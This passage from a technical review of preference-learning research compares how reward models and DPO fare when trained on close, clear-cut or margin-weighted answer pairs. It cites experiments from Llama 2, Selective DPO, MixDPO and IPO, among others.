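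The two determinant rules did best for a given number of labels, and their results varied less over five runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped. The paper shows the advantage as learning curves but doesn't give an overall figure for how many labels the rules save.

Choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50% did worse than the determinant rules, as did choosing the pairs with the largest predicted gaps or choosing the most varied features without regard to the outcome. The experiment therefore supports choosing uncertain pairs that also differ in informative ways, which is a narrower claim than "choose the closest pairs". The 50% rule improved more than any other rule when comparisons could involve answers to different prompts.

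Inflated reliability can't explain these results, because stretching a scale doesn't improve a ranking. But a reward model doesn't get tired or confused when two answers are close, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would label the chosen pairs accurately enough to keep the advantage.

Exam researchers have since adopted the same criterion. In simulations, *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* found patterns of script quality similar to those from comparing every pair, with far fewer comparisons.

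### Training on pairs that another model finds hard

Many developers already have more labelled pairs than they want to train on. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use a language model already trained with DPO to select a subset. This saves training time but doesn't reduce labelling, since raters must judge every pair first.

Qi and colleagues calculate each pair's implicit reward gap using two versions of Llama 3, one from before DPO training and one from after. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and train a separate model on them.

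Qi and colleagues give two reasons for preferring small gaps. The weight of a DPO update, σ(−gap), grows as the gap shrinks, and the outcome is most uncertain when the gap is zero. Both reasons favour near-ties if no gap is negative, which they assume for well-labelled data. But their method ranks gaps by signed value, so it selects a pair with a gap of −5 before one with a gap of 0. The first pairs it selects are those where the selector scores the losing answer furthest above the winning one.

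When the selector disagrees with a pair's label, the selector may not have learned the relevant distinction, or the label may be wrong. For example, a selector that strongly preferred the correct answer to the question about *Zulu Dawn* would put that mislabelled pair near the front. If the selector disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, the whole subset consists of such pairs. The uncertainty argument does not cover them, because a selector with a gap of −5 is confident.

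The argument about weights also applies to the selector, but the model in training starts with a gap of zero on every pair. The argument carries over to that model only if the same pairs are hard for different models. Qi and colleagues tested this on one data set by replacing the Llama 3 selector with models from two other families. The resulting reward models scored 74.9% and 75.0%, compared with 75.9% for the original selector.

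The main experiments used one data set of human preferences, SHP, and three with automatically generated labels. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the DPO models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares answers.

| Data set | Reward model: selected 10% | Reward model: random 10% | Reward model: all data | DPO: selected 10% | DPO: random 10% | DPO: all data |
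|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data every time. They also did better than three other selection methods in nearly every overall comparison. One selects text that is hard to compress, one selects varied examples, and one selects pairs with large gaps and little uncertainty. The exception was RLHFlow, where selecting text that is hard to compress produced a better reward model.

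The subset chosen by Qi and colleagues did less well against the full data than their paper suggests. They write that it won in over 67.5% of the reward-model cases, but their figures show 11 wins out of 20, counting four categories and a total for each of the four data sets. The subset won on only one of the four totals. It lost on reasoning every time, and on Skywork its reasoning score was 61.4%, against 83.5% for the full data.

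With DPO, the subset beat the full data in seven of eight comparisons, counting win rates with and without the adjustment for length. A random tenth also beat the full data in four of the eight, so some of the advantage came from simply using less data. The subset's adjusted win rate was 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points higher than that of random pairs, which is the fairest measure of what the selection added.

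The most extreme pairs in the ranking may be poor training data. On SHP, a reward model trained on the first 5% of the ranking had an accuracy of only 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the first 10% and 71.1% for the first 15%. The 5% subset still had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the successful UltraFeedback subset, so its size alone probably doesn't explain the poor result. Wrong labels at the front of the ranking could explain it. Other experiments have also found that hard pairs damage training.

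Even so, the method can save time. On Skywork, calculating the gaps, selecting the pairs and running DPO took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on all the data. The selected answers were somewhat longer than average, but choosing the longest 10% of pairs gave a reward-model accuracy of only 73.0%, while choosing by gap gave 75.9%.

### Mixing close pairs with wider ones

Developers can train on a mixture of close pairs and more clearly separated ones. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) deliberately used such a mixture to build reward models for Chinese legal answers. They had five language models answer each question, then rated the answers separately on style, legal content and reasoning, using a detailed scoring guide that combined fixed rules with verdicts from a judge.

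The researchers used these scores to pair answers at three levels. They matched the top answer with the nearest lower-scoring answer in the high range, strong answers with middling ones, and middling answers with much weaker ones. The close pairs at the top were meant to teach the reward model fine distinctions between strong answers, while the others kept it accurate over the rest of the range. Closeness here was measured by the gap in scores, whereas Shen and colleagues and Qi and colleagues used predicted gaps.

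The trained reward models chose better answers than the scoring guide that had produced their training data. On style, they picked the authentic legal text over a generated one 81.8% of the time, against 79.0% for the guide. When choosing among five answers, they averaged 66.3 on legal content, against 60.3 for the guide, and 50.5 on reasoning, against 47.8. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the reward models' finer scores, which can separate answers that receive the same score under the guide. A general-purpose reward model trained on far more data did better on legal content, with 68.0.

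Reinforcement learning with the reward models also improved a language model that had already been trained on good example answers. Its style score rose from 7.3 to 8.5 out of 10 and its legal-content score from 60.6 to 66.7, but its reasoning score rose only from 56.0 to 56.4. Cai and colleagues did not train a version without the close pairs, so the gains could have come from the wider pairs, the scoring guide or the mixture as a whole.

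## The case for training on clear-cut pairs

Many researchers instead recommend training on pairs in which one answer is plainly better and dropping the close ones. They argue that verdicts on close pairs are often wrong, and that even correct verdicts may depend on distinctions the model can't yet learn. With DPO, training on two similar answers can also make both less probable.

### Why wide gaps give cleaner labels

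With one vote per pair, a developer has a 40% chance of recording the wrong winner for B and C, the two good answers about the wine stain, but only a 2% chance for A and B. The usual loss function treats both recorded winners as certain.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, compared this loss with an ideal one that weights the two possible verdicts by their true chances, p and 1 − p. If the rater picked the better answer, the two losses differ by

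(1 − p) × predicted gap

Lin and colleagues average the square of this error over a data set and conclude that this average is smallest when p is high and differs little between pairs. Their formula treats p and the predicted gap as unrelated, although the gap grows with p. If the reward model predicts every gap correctly, the error is zero for a tie, largest at a gap of about 1.3 and smaller beyond that. The error in the slope of the loss supports their conclusion better, because it equals 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 for a tie to 0.018 at a gap of 4.

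Errors in individual votes average out over many independent votes. The variance of a single vote is p(1 − p), which is also its Fisher information about the gap, so the pairs whose votes are most informative about the gap also have the noisiest labels. Advocates of training on clear-cut pairs emphasize the noise, while their critics emphasize the information.

More votes would reduce the noise, but Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the win rate of a tied pair to within 10 percentage points takes 97 votes. Instead, they train a reward model on all the pairs and keep only those with the widest predicted gaps.

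To check whether these gaps track agreement, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half, and it matched the human label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the narrowest gaps, all 12 verdicts agreed for fewer than 40%.

The main experiments used Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the data. The table gives the best win rate for each way of choosing pairs.

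| Model and training method | All pairs | Random subset | Widest predicted gaps | Share kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Lin and colleagues reported the best of several subset sizes for both the filtered data and the random subsets, so both had the same advantage. When they kept the pairs with the narrowest gaps instead, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%. Dropping too many close pairs also hurt, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified idea of what raters want.

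The filtered data hardly changed the reward models' accuracy on new pairs, but it raised the average probability they gave to the human verdict, which means their predicted gaps grew. Wider gaps affect reinforcement learning much as a smaller β does, so some of the improvement may have come from stronger training rather than more accurate reward models.

A stricter filter doesn't always help. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that trains a model in rounds on its own answers. In theory, the loss uses each answer's probability of winning, but developers keep only pairs with a large gap in scores so that they can treat the better answer's probability as 1. Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum gap from 1 to 5 points on a scale of 0 to 6, and the length-adjusted win rate changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. They ran each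 setting once, and the number of training pairs changed along with the minimum gap.

### Why wide gaps are easier to learn

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from a simple observation. A reward model puts two answers in the right order whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the true gap. An error of 0.5 can reverse a gap of 0.4 but not a gap of 4. Their guarantee has the form

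accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k − C / (k² × connectivity)

for whichever k gives the highest value. C shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Connectivity measures how tightly the compared pairs constrain the rewards of the answers in the test. It is low if two reward functions can agree on nearly every training pair and still disagree about the test answers.

In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the order of the rewards but spaced them evenly, which widened the smallest gaps. A small neural network then learned the order much more accurately from few comparisons. The improvement was greatest on the pairs whose rewards had been closest, and it shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

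This result concerns the rewards behind the verdicts, so it supports filtering only indirectly. Discarding close pairs doesn't widen the true gap between any two answers, and the reward model may still have to rank close answers later. In another simulation, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the losing answers were. Making them much worse or much better than usual lowered connectivity, and accuracy was poor wherever connectivity was low.

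They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. The SHP data had the narrowest predicted gaps but the highest connectivity, and its model was 78.4% accurate. The two safety-focused data sets had wider gaps but lower connectivity, and their models were 74.0% and 74.8% accurate. UltraFeedback's own training pairs had the widest gaps and fairly high connectivity, and their model was 82.2% accurate. Because the four data sets cover different subjects, the effects of gap width and connectivity can't be separated, but the results suggest that wide gaps don't make up for comparing the wrong kinds of answers.

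### Making the gap wider on purpose

Developers can also create clear-cut pairs without a rater by taking the winning answer from a stronger model and the losing answer from a weaker one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on pairs whose winning answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model. The trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than one trained on the original Tülu 3 data, which had much stronger winning answers. The difference between the two answers apparently mattered more than how good either one was.

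*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of language models, used the same idea. Further training to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made the Olmo model worse. Pairing the same reasoning with much worse answers and training on the pairs with DPO provided a useful signal again.

Such pairs can teach the wrong lesson if they all come from the same two models. Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how often a reader could identify the winner from that feature alone:

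accuracy = ½ + ½ × |0.9 − 0.3| = 80%

More data from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut, but using a varied pool of models can, because the model that uses many bullet points then sometimes writes the losing answer.

In experiments on a small model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, training on data from many models with verdicts from a judge raised the average benchmark score by 4.80 points, while data from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. For most of the models tested, adding more models to the pool recovered part of the difference even without a judge. A clear-cut pair therefore gives a clean training signal only if the obvious difference between its answers is the one the developer cares about.

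### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Gao, Li and colleagues argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) that even correctly labelled pairs can harm training if they are too hard for the model. They first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, they recorded the "learned step", the point in DPO training after which the predicted gap stays above 0.4. They trained four models on ten samples of training data each, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order across the 40 runs.

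Finding the learned step means testing the model after every update, so Gao and colleagues looked for a measure that took less compute. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half and calculated its DPO loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this for three random splits and averaged the three losses for each pair. This validation loss had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the learned step.

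A pair can be hard in this sense without being a near-tie. A loss above 0.69 means that a model scores the losing answer higher, so the hardest pairs are those on which the trained models' scores contradict the label most strongly. Qi, Xu and Jin keep the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, so they would select these pairs first.

Gao and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner collection, Argilla-7k. They used all the pairs in random order, all the pairs sorted from easy to hard, or only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. On both data sets, all four models did better when trained on only the easier pairs. When the pairs were sorted from easy to hard, performance declined once training reached the hard ones. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came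 from leaving out the hard pairs.

Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. The "9–16%" gains reported in the paper are these differences in percentage points. Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, and adjusting for length reduces the gains to 12.0 points for Mistral-7B and 6.7 for Llama-3-8B.

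The hard pairs also contained useful material, particularly mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored lower on GSM8K with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

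To test whether difficulty depends on the model's capacity, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of Argilla-7k, starting with the easiest pairs. Curves fitted to the results peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. They conclude that larger models can learn from harder pairs. But larger models may also be better at ranking mislabeled pairs last, which would put more good pairs before the bad ones and also make the peak come later.

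### What flipping the labels shows

When Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k and retrained Mistral-7B, its performance still dropped. Flipping the labels should have helped if hard pairs do harm because their labels are wrong.

This rules out most of those labels being wrong, but many still could have been. If 30 of every 100 hard pairs have the wrong label, flipping all 100 labels corrects 30 and spoils 70. For near-ties, flipping replaces one almost arbitrary label with another. The test also used the cleaner of the two data sets. Performance fell further on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, so label noise probably accounts for some of the harm there.

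A more selective test on UltraFeedback gives stronger evidence. Gao and colleagues flipped only the labels that were wrong according to the reward model ArmoRM. Length-adjusted win rates rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B, while Selective DPO reached 27.1% and 24.9%. Treating every label as only 60% likely to be correct didn't help much either. These results suggest that correcting labels doesn't work as well as dropping hard pairs, but ArmoRM is sometimes wrong too, as when it scored "Impis" higher in the question about *Zulu Dawn*.

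Gao and colleagues also tried different learning rates and mixed random pairs into every batch in case the model was forgetting the easy ones, but neither change prevented the decline.

### How DPO can make the better answer less probable

Part of the harm may come from DPO itself. Its loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log probabilities, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable. For example, the loss falls by the same amount whether training halves the preferred answer's probability and divides the rejected answer's by 20, or leaves the preferred answer's unchanged and divides the rejected answer's by 10. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement and explained why similar answers make it worse.

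A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, its hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of its own, and the token's score is the inner product of the two: multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The model then converts all the scores into probabilities that sum to one. When DPO teaches the model to prefer one token to another, it moves the hidden embedding in the direction

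winner's list − loser's list

Anything the two tokens share cancels out. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "No" has the list (2, 0), "Never" has (2, −1) and "Yes" has (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the embedding in the direction (0, 1). One full step leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
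|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 41% |
| Never | 10% | 3% |
| Yes | 30% | 56% |

The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, as the training data asked, but its most likely answer is "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. In each run, they trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" over ten prompts fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they taught Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose.

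For longer answers, they derived a similarity score called CHES. Write H for the sum of the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of an answer. Then

CHES = ⟨H_winner, H_loser⟩ − ‖H_winner‖²

The first term, the inner product of the two sums, reflects how much lowering the loser's probability also lowers the winner's. The second reflects how much the winner's own update raises its probability. A higher CHES score therefore predicts more displacement.

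The researchers tested the score by running DPO on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each set with a different level of similarity between the two answers in a pair. The higher a set's CHES score, the more probability the preferred answers lost, and in the sets with the lowest scores they gained probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

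Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write pairs of answers to harmful requests, then trained it to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the pair taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. When they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose.

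The problem is in the loss, since "No" really was the preferred answer and its probability still collapsed. In the safety experiment, adding a term that rewards the model for imitating the preferred answers also prevented the drop, without changing the labels. A separate reward model trained on the same pairs doesn't have this problem, because its scores don't have to sum to one, so one answer's score can rise without lowering another's.

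Likelihood displacement is thus an argument against training DPO on similar answers, but similar answers are not always near-ties. Two refusals may be both almost identical and equally good. However, two equally good essays may have little in common, and similar answers can differ greatly in quality, as Xie and colleagues' working and broken programs do.

### Imitating the better answer instead

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that DPO handles close pairs badly, but they would keep the pairs and change the loss. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two answers' scores, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Win rates fell as the gaps shrank. Each group had the same number of pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

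Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the pairs with a scored gap of at least 0.5, starting with the widest. It then trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in the remaining 7,387 pairs:

loss = −average log probability per token of the preferred answer

This loss doesn't depend on the other answer, so training with it can't lower the preferred answer's probability to widen the gap between them. The table compares the methods on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, all scored by a judge. Arena-Hard reports win rates, and MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale.

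| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 4.98 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

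MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, but on Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B scored lower with MixDPO than with ordinary DPO, so the improvement is less consistent than Pang and colleagues claim. Selective DPO also did much worse here than in Gao and colleagues' tests. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through preference training, its length-adjusted win rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO and 29.5% for MixDPO. Either the benefit of dropping hard pairs depends heavily on the set-up, or something went wrong in the reproduction.

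MixDPO is also sensitive to its threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5, which uses about half the pairs for imitation, the win rate fell to 3.8%, almost exactly the model's starting rate.

In the most informative comparison, three versions of Llama-3-8B received the same DPO training on pairs with wider gaps. One then continued with DPO on the close pairs, one stopped, and one imitated the preferred answers from the close pairs. Imitation gave the best length-adjusted win rate with little loss in the raw one. But it may have helped simply because the answers were good, regardless of which one the rater preferred. Imitating the losing answers instead would show whether the rater's preferences on close pairs contributed anything. Imitation also works only while the model can still learn from the answers, as the Olmo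 3 team found.

Other recent work changes DPO's loss more directly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against the losing answer, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that discourages changes in the two answers' total probability. The ComPO method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) handles pairs with small gaps separately and can be added to existing methods. If these methods work, displacement will no longer be a reason to discard close pairs, though their labels will be as noisy as before.

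## The case for loss functions that use the size of the gap

MixDPO changes the loss for close pairs, while other researchers change it for clear-cut ones. The weight of a clear-cut pair in training shrinks to almost nothing once the model predicts the verdict. These researchers argue that training should keep widening the gap when one answer is far better, and that the loss therefore needs some measure of how much better it is.

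### What a margin changes

The simplest method subtracts an amount m, the margin, from the predicted gap:

loss = −log σ(predicted gap − m)

With a margin of m, the weight of a verdict is σ(m − predicted gap). At a predicted gap of 4, the weight is 0.018 without a margin and 0.27 with a margin of 3, about 15 times as much. With that margin, the weight doesn't fall to 0.018 until the predicted gap reaches 7.

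A margin delays the point at which learning fades, but it doesn't set a target for the gap. If every vote goes the same way, the best estimate of the gap is still infinite. If there are upsets, the estimate is finite but too high. Suppose the true gap is 4, so the better answer loses about once in 56 votes, and every rater marks the chosen answer as so much better that the verdict gets a margin of 3. The predicted gap then settles near 7, which under the Bradley–Terry model means one loss in about 1,100 votes, so the scores no longer give the odds of winning.

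The margin also adds no information about which of two strong answers is better. In the wine-stain example, raters would probably call both B and C far better than A, which recommends bleach. Both comparisons get the same margin, and training moves B and C away from A by similar amounts. The order of B and C still depends on votes between the two, or on what the model has learned from similar answers. A very fine and reliable strength label could help by showing that C beats A by slightly more than B does, but that information would come from the rater, not the loss.

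### Llama 2's four levels of preference

Meta used a margin when training the reward models for its chat model (*Llama 2*, 2023). Raters wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

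It tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness model. The table gives the margin for each level and the reward model's accuracy on new pairs.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin, value of m | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margin, value of m | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy without a margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
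| Accuracy with the small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with the large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margin helped most on the clearest pairs, where the large margin added 1.6 percentage points to accuracy. On the closest pairs, the large margin did slightly worse than no margin. These effects are small. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons per batch, so the test set had at most 14,000 pairs. With that many pairs, half a point is only a little more than one standard error. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that, because all three models judged the same pairs.

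Accuracy depended far more on how clear a pair was than on the loss. The final helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of the clearest pairs and 54.7% of the closest, while the final safety model was right on 94.3% and 55.3%. Meta argued that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model. But this experiment tested only the reward model, not the answers of a language model trained with it.

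The margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and the large margin had a stronger effect. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift. A developer who adds a margin without raising β also lets the language model move further from its starting point.

As the chat model improved, the share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply. Those pairs have a margin of zero, which makes their loss the same as the ordinary loss, so the method affected a shrinking share of the pairs.

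Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling", without figures. One plausible explanation is that a reward model with more data can learn the sizes of the gaps from how consistently raters choose between similar answers, so the strength label adds less. Meta also filtered out pairs with similar answers, so it had not concluded that close pairs deserved more attention. According to Lambert, using preference strength in training had still not become standard practice by September 2026.

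### A finite target for every pair

Identity preference optimization, or IPO, addresses a different problem. Azar and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to stop the overfitting that, according to *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), occurs when a few unanimous votes imply an infinite gap. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error:

loss = (L − 1/(2β))²

L is the change in the log odds of the winner over the loser since training began. DPO's predicted gap is β × L. IPO's target for this gap is ½, so its target for L is 1/(2β). When β is 0.1, the target for L is 5, and training pushes the odds of the winner over the loser toward 148 times their starting value. If the gap overshoots the target, the slope of the loss changes sign and training pulls the gap back, which a margin never does.

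If a pair has many votes and the better answer wins a share p of them, the average loss is lowest at

predicted gap = p − ½

The gap is therefore 0.48 for B over A, where B won 98 votes to 2, and 0.10 for C over B, where C won 60 to 40. The Bradley–Terry estimates were 3.9 and 0.4. Because IPO measures the gap in win rate instead of log odds, a small error in a win rate near 0% or 100% changes the gap only slightly. Xu and Kankanhalli's change from 99% to 98.01%, which turned a predicted 67% win rate into a tie, moves IPO's gap by only 0.01. But IPO also treats an answer that wins 98% of the time and one that wins 99.9% as almost equally good.

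Most pairs have only one vote, and IPO gives all of those the same target of ½. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal on pairs whose true gap is smaller than ½ and weakens it on pairs whose true gap is larger. IPO therefore limits the size of the gap the model learns, but its target contains no information about the size of the true gap. SLiC, another method from 2023, also applies one fixed margin to every pair.

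IPO can reach its target exactly and still leave two answers in the wrong order, because it measures change from the starting model. Suppose that model gives the loser a log probability 8 higher than the winner's. With a target of 5, training reduces the gap to 3 and the loss to zero, but the loser is still about 20 times as probable as the winner. Gaps this large are easy to reach because log probabilities add up over all the tokens in an answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains that the target has to be large enough to overcome the starting model's worst mistake.

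IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either. It sets a target for the ratio between two answers' probabilities, but both probabilities can become very low while the ratio stays at that target. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that if the data leave out some possible answers, a model can minimize IPO's loss and still be arbitrarily bad.

### Where the margin comes from

The main objection to margins that vary from pair to pair is that they are only as reliable as the information about preference strength used to set them. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 between two answers, and each rater calls their own choice "significantly better". With a margin of 3 on every verdict, the predicted gap settles at 2.3, compared with 0.4 without a margin. A gap of 2.3 corresponds to a 91% predicted win rate for an answer that only 60% of raters preferred.

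Many developers have no strength labels and let a model supply the margin. Offset DPO (Amini and colleagues, 2024) subtracts an offset from DPO's predicted gap. According to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a reward model both labels the pairs and provides the offsets, so one mistake affects both the label and the offset. If ArmoRM's 6.2-point preference for the wrong answer were used as the offset on the *Zulu Dawn* pair, the pair would start training with a weight of 0.998 instead of 0.5. It would also keep pushing the model towards the wrong answer long after ordinary DPO had nearly stopped.

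A language model can also supply the labels. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 label part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data on a four-level scale much like Meta's. Training with the resulting margins raised a reward model's accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had labeled and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the full test set, gains about as small as Meta's.

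To avoid the cost of labelling, Qin and colleagues also proposed taking the margin from the reward model's own predictions during training. They average the predicted gaps in each batch and use that average as the margin for every pair whose gap is smaller, while pairs with larger gaps get the ordinary loss. If a batch contained two pairs, with gaps of 0.4 and 4, the average would be 2.2. The close pair's weight would rise from 0.40 to 0.86, and the wide pair's would stay at 0.018. This is nearly the opposite of what Meta intended the margin to do, because it widens the narrowest gaps whether or not the answers really differ.

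In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) estimated strength more carefully. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders and averaged the ten predicted gaps for each pair. On Anthropic's data, the average contradicted the recorded label for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, with an average gap of −5.9, a user asked how to study for a test efficiently, and the label favoured "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

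To check the estimates, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the pairs in the group with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% in the group with estimates closest to zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest estimates. The estimates therefore contained information, even though they came from one-bit verdicts.

They tried three ways of using it. The first adds the average gap as a margin. (The printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, but the text describes the usual form.) The second reverses the labels the ten models contradicted most strongly. The third turns the average gap μ into a soft label, σ(μ), and trains the new model to predict that probability:

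loss = −σ(μ) log σ(predicted gap) − (1 − σ(μ)) log σ(−predicted gap)

This loss is lowest when the predicted gap equals μ, so its target is finite, as in IPO, but varies from pair to pair. For the pair about studying, the target is negative and training favours the sensible advice. A loss with a margin always trains the model towards the recorded label. A strongly negative margin makes this effect weak at first, but if the model learns from other pairs to prefer the advice by 5.9 points, training on the bad label counters that preference with a weight of one half.

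The table compares language models trained with each reward model against a baseline trained with the ordinary reward model, in wins, ties and losses out of 100 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The last column gives scores on MT-Bench, where the baseline scored 5.82.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22–72–6 | 21–58–21 | 65–10–25 | 6.11 |
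| Reversed labels | 66–24–10 | 20–60–20 | 53–5–42 | 6.22 |
| Soft labels | 69–24–7 | 24–60–16 | 64–8–28 | 6.32 |

The margin alone helped a great deal with summaries, where the ten models contradicted only about 15% of the labels. On Anthropic's noisier data, it did not improve helpfulness, and it improved harmlessness much less than the two methods that can overrule a label. Each test used 100 prompts, so only the larger differences mean much, but those are consistent with the objection that knowing how strong a preference is helps less when its direction is often wrong.

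### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues accept that people are poor at putting numbers on the strength of a preference. Raters who agree on which answer is better may still use a scale differently. Their remedy is to have raters compare pairs as well as answers. A rater sees two pairs, each with its winner marked, and picks the pair in which the winner is further ahead. For the wine stain, a rater would easily say that B's advantage over the bleach answer is larger than C's advantage over B.

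The answer shows that one gap exceeds another, so the smaller gap can serve as a margin for the larger:

loss = −log σ(predicted gap of the stronger preference − predicted gap of the weaker one)

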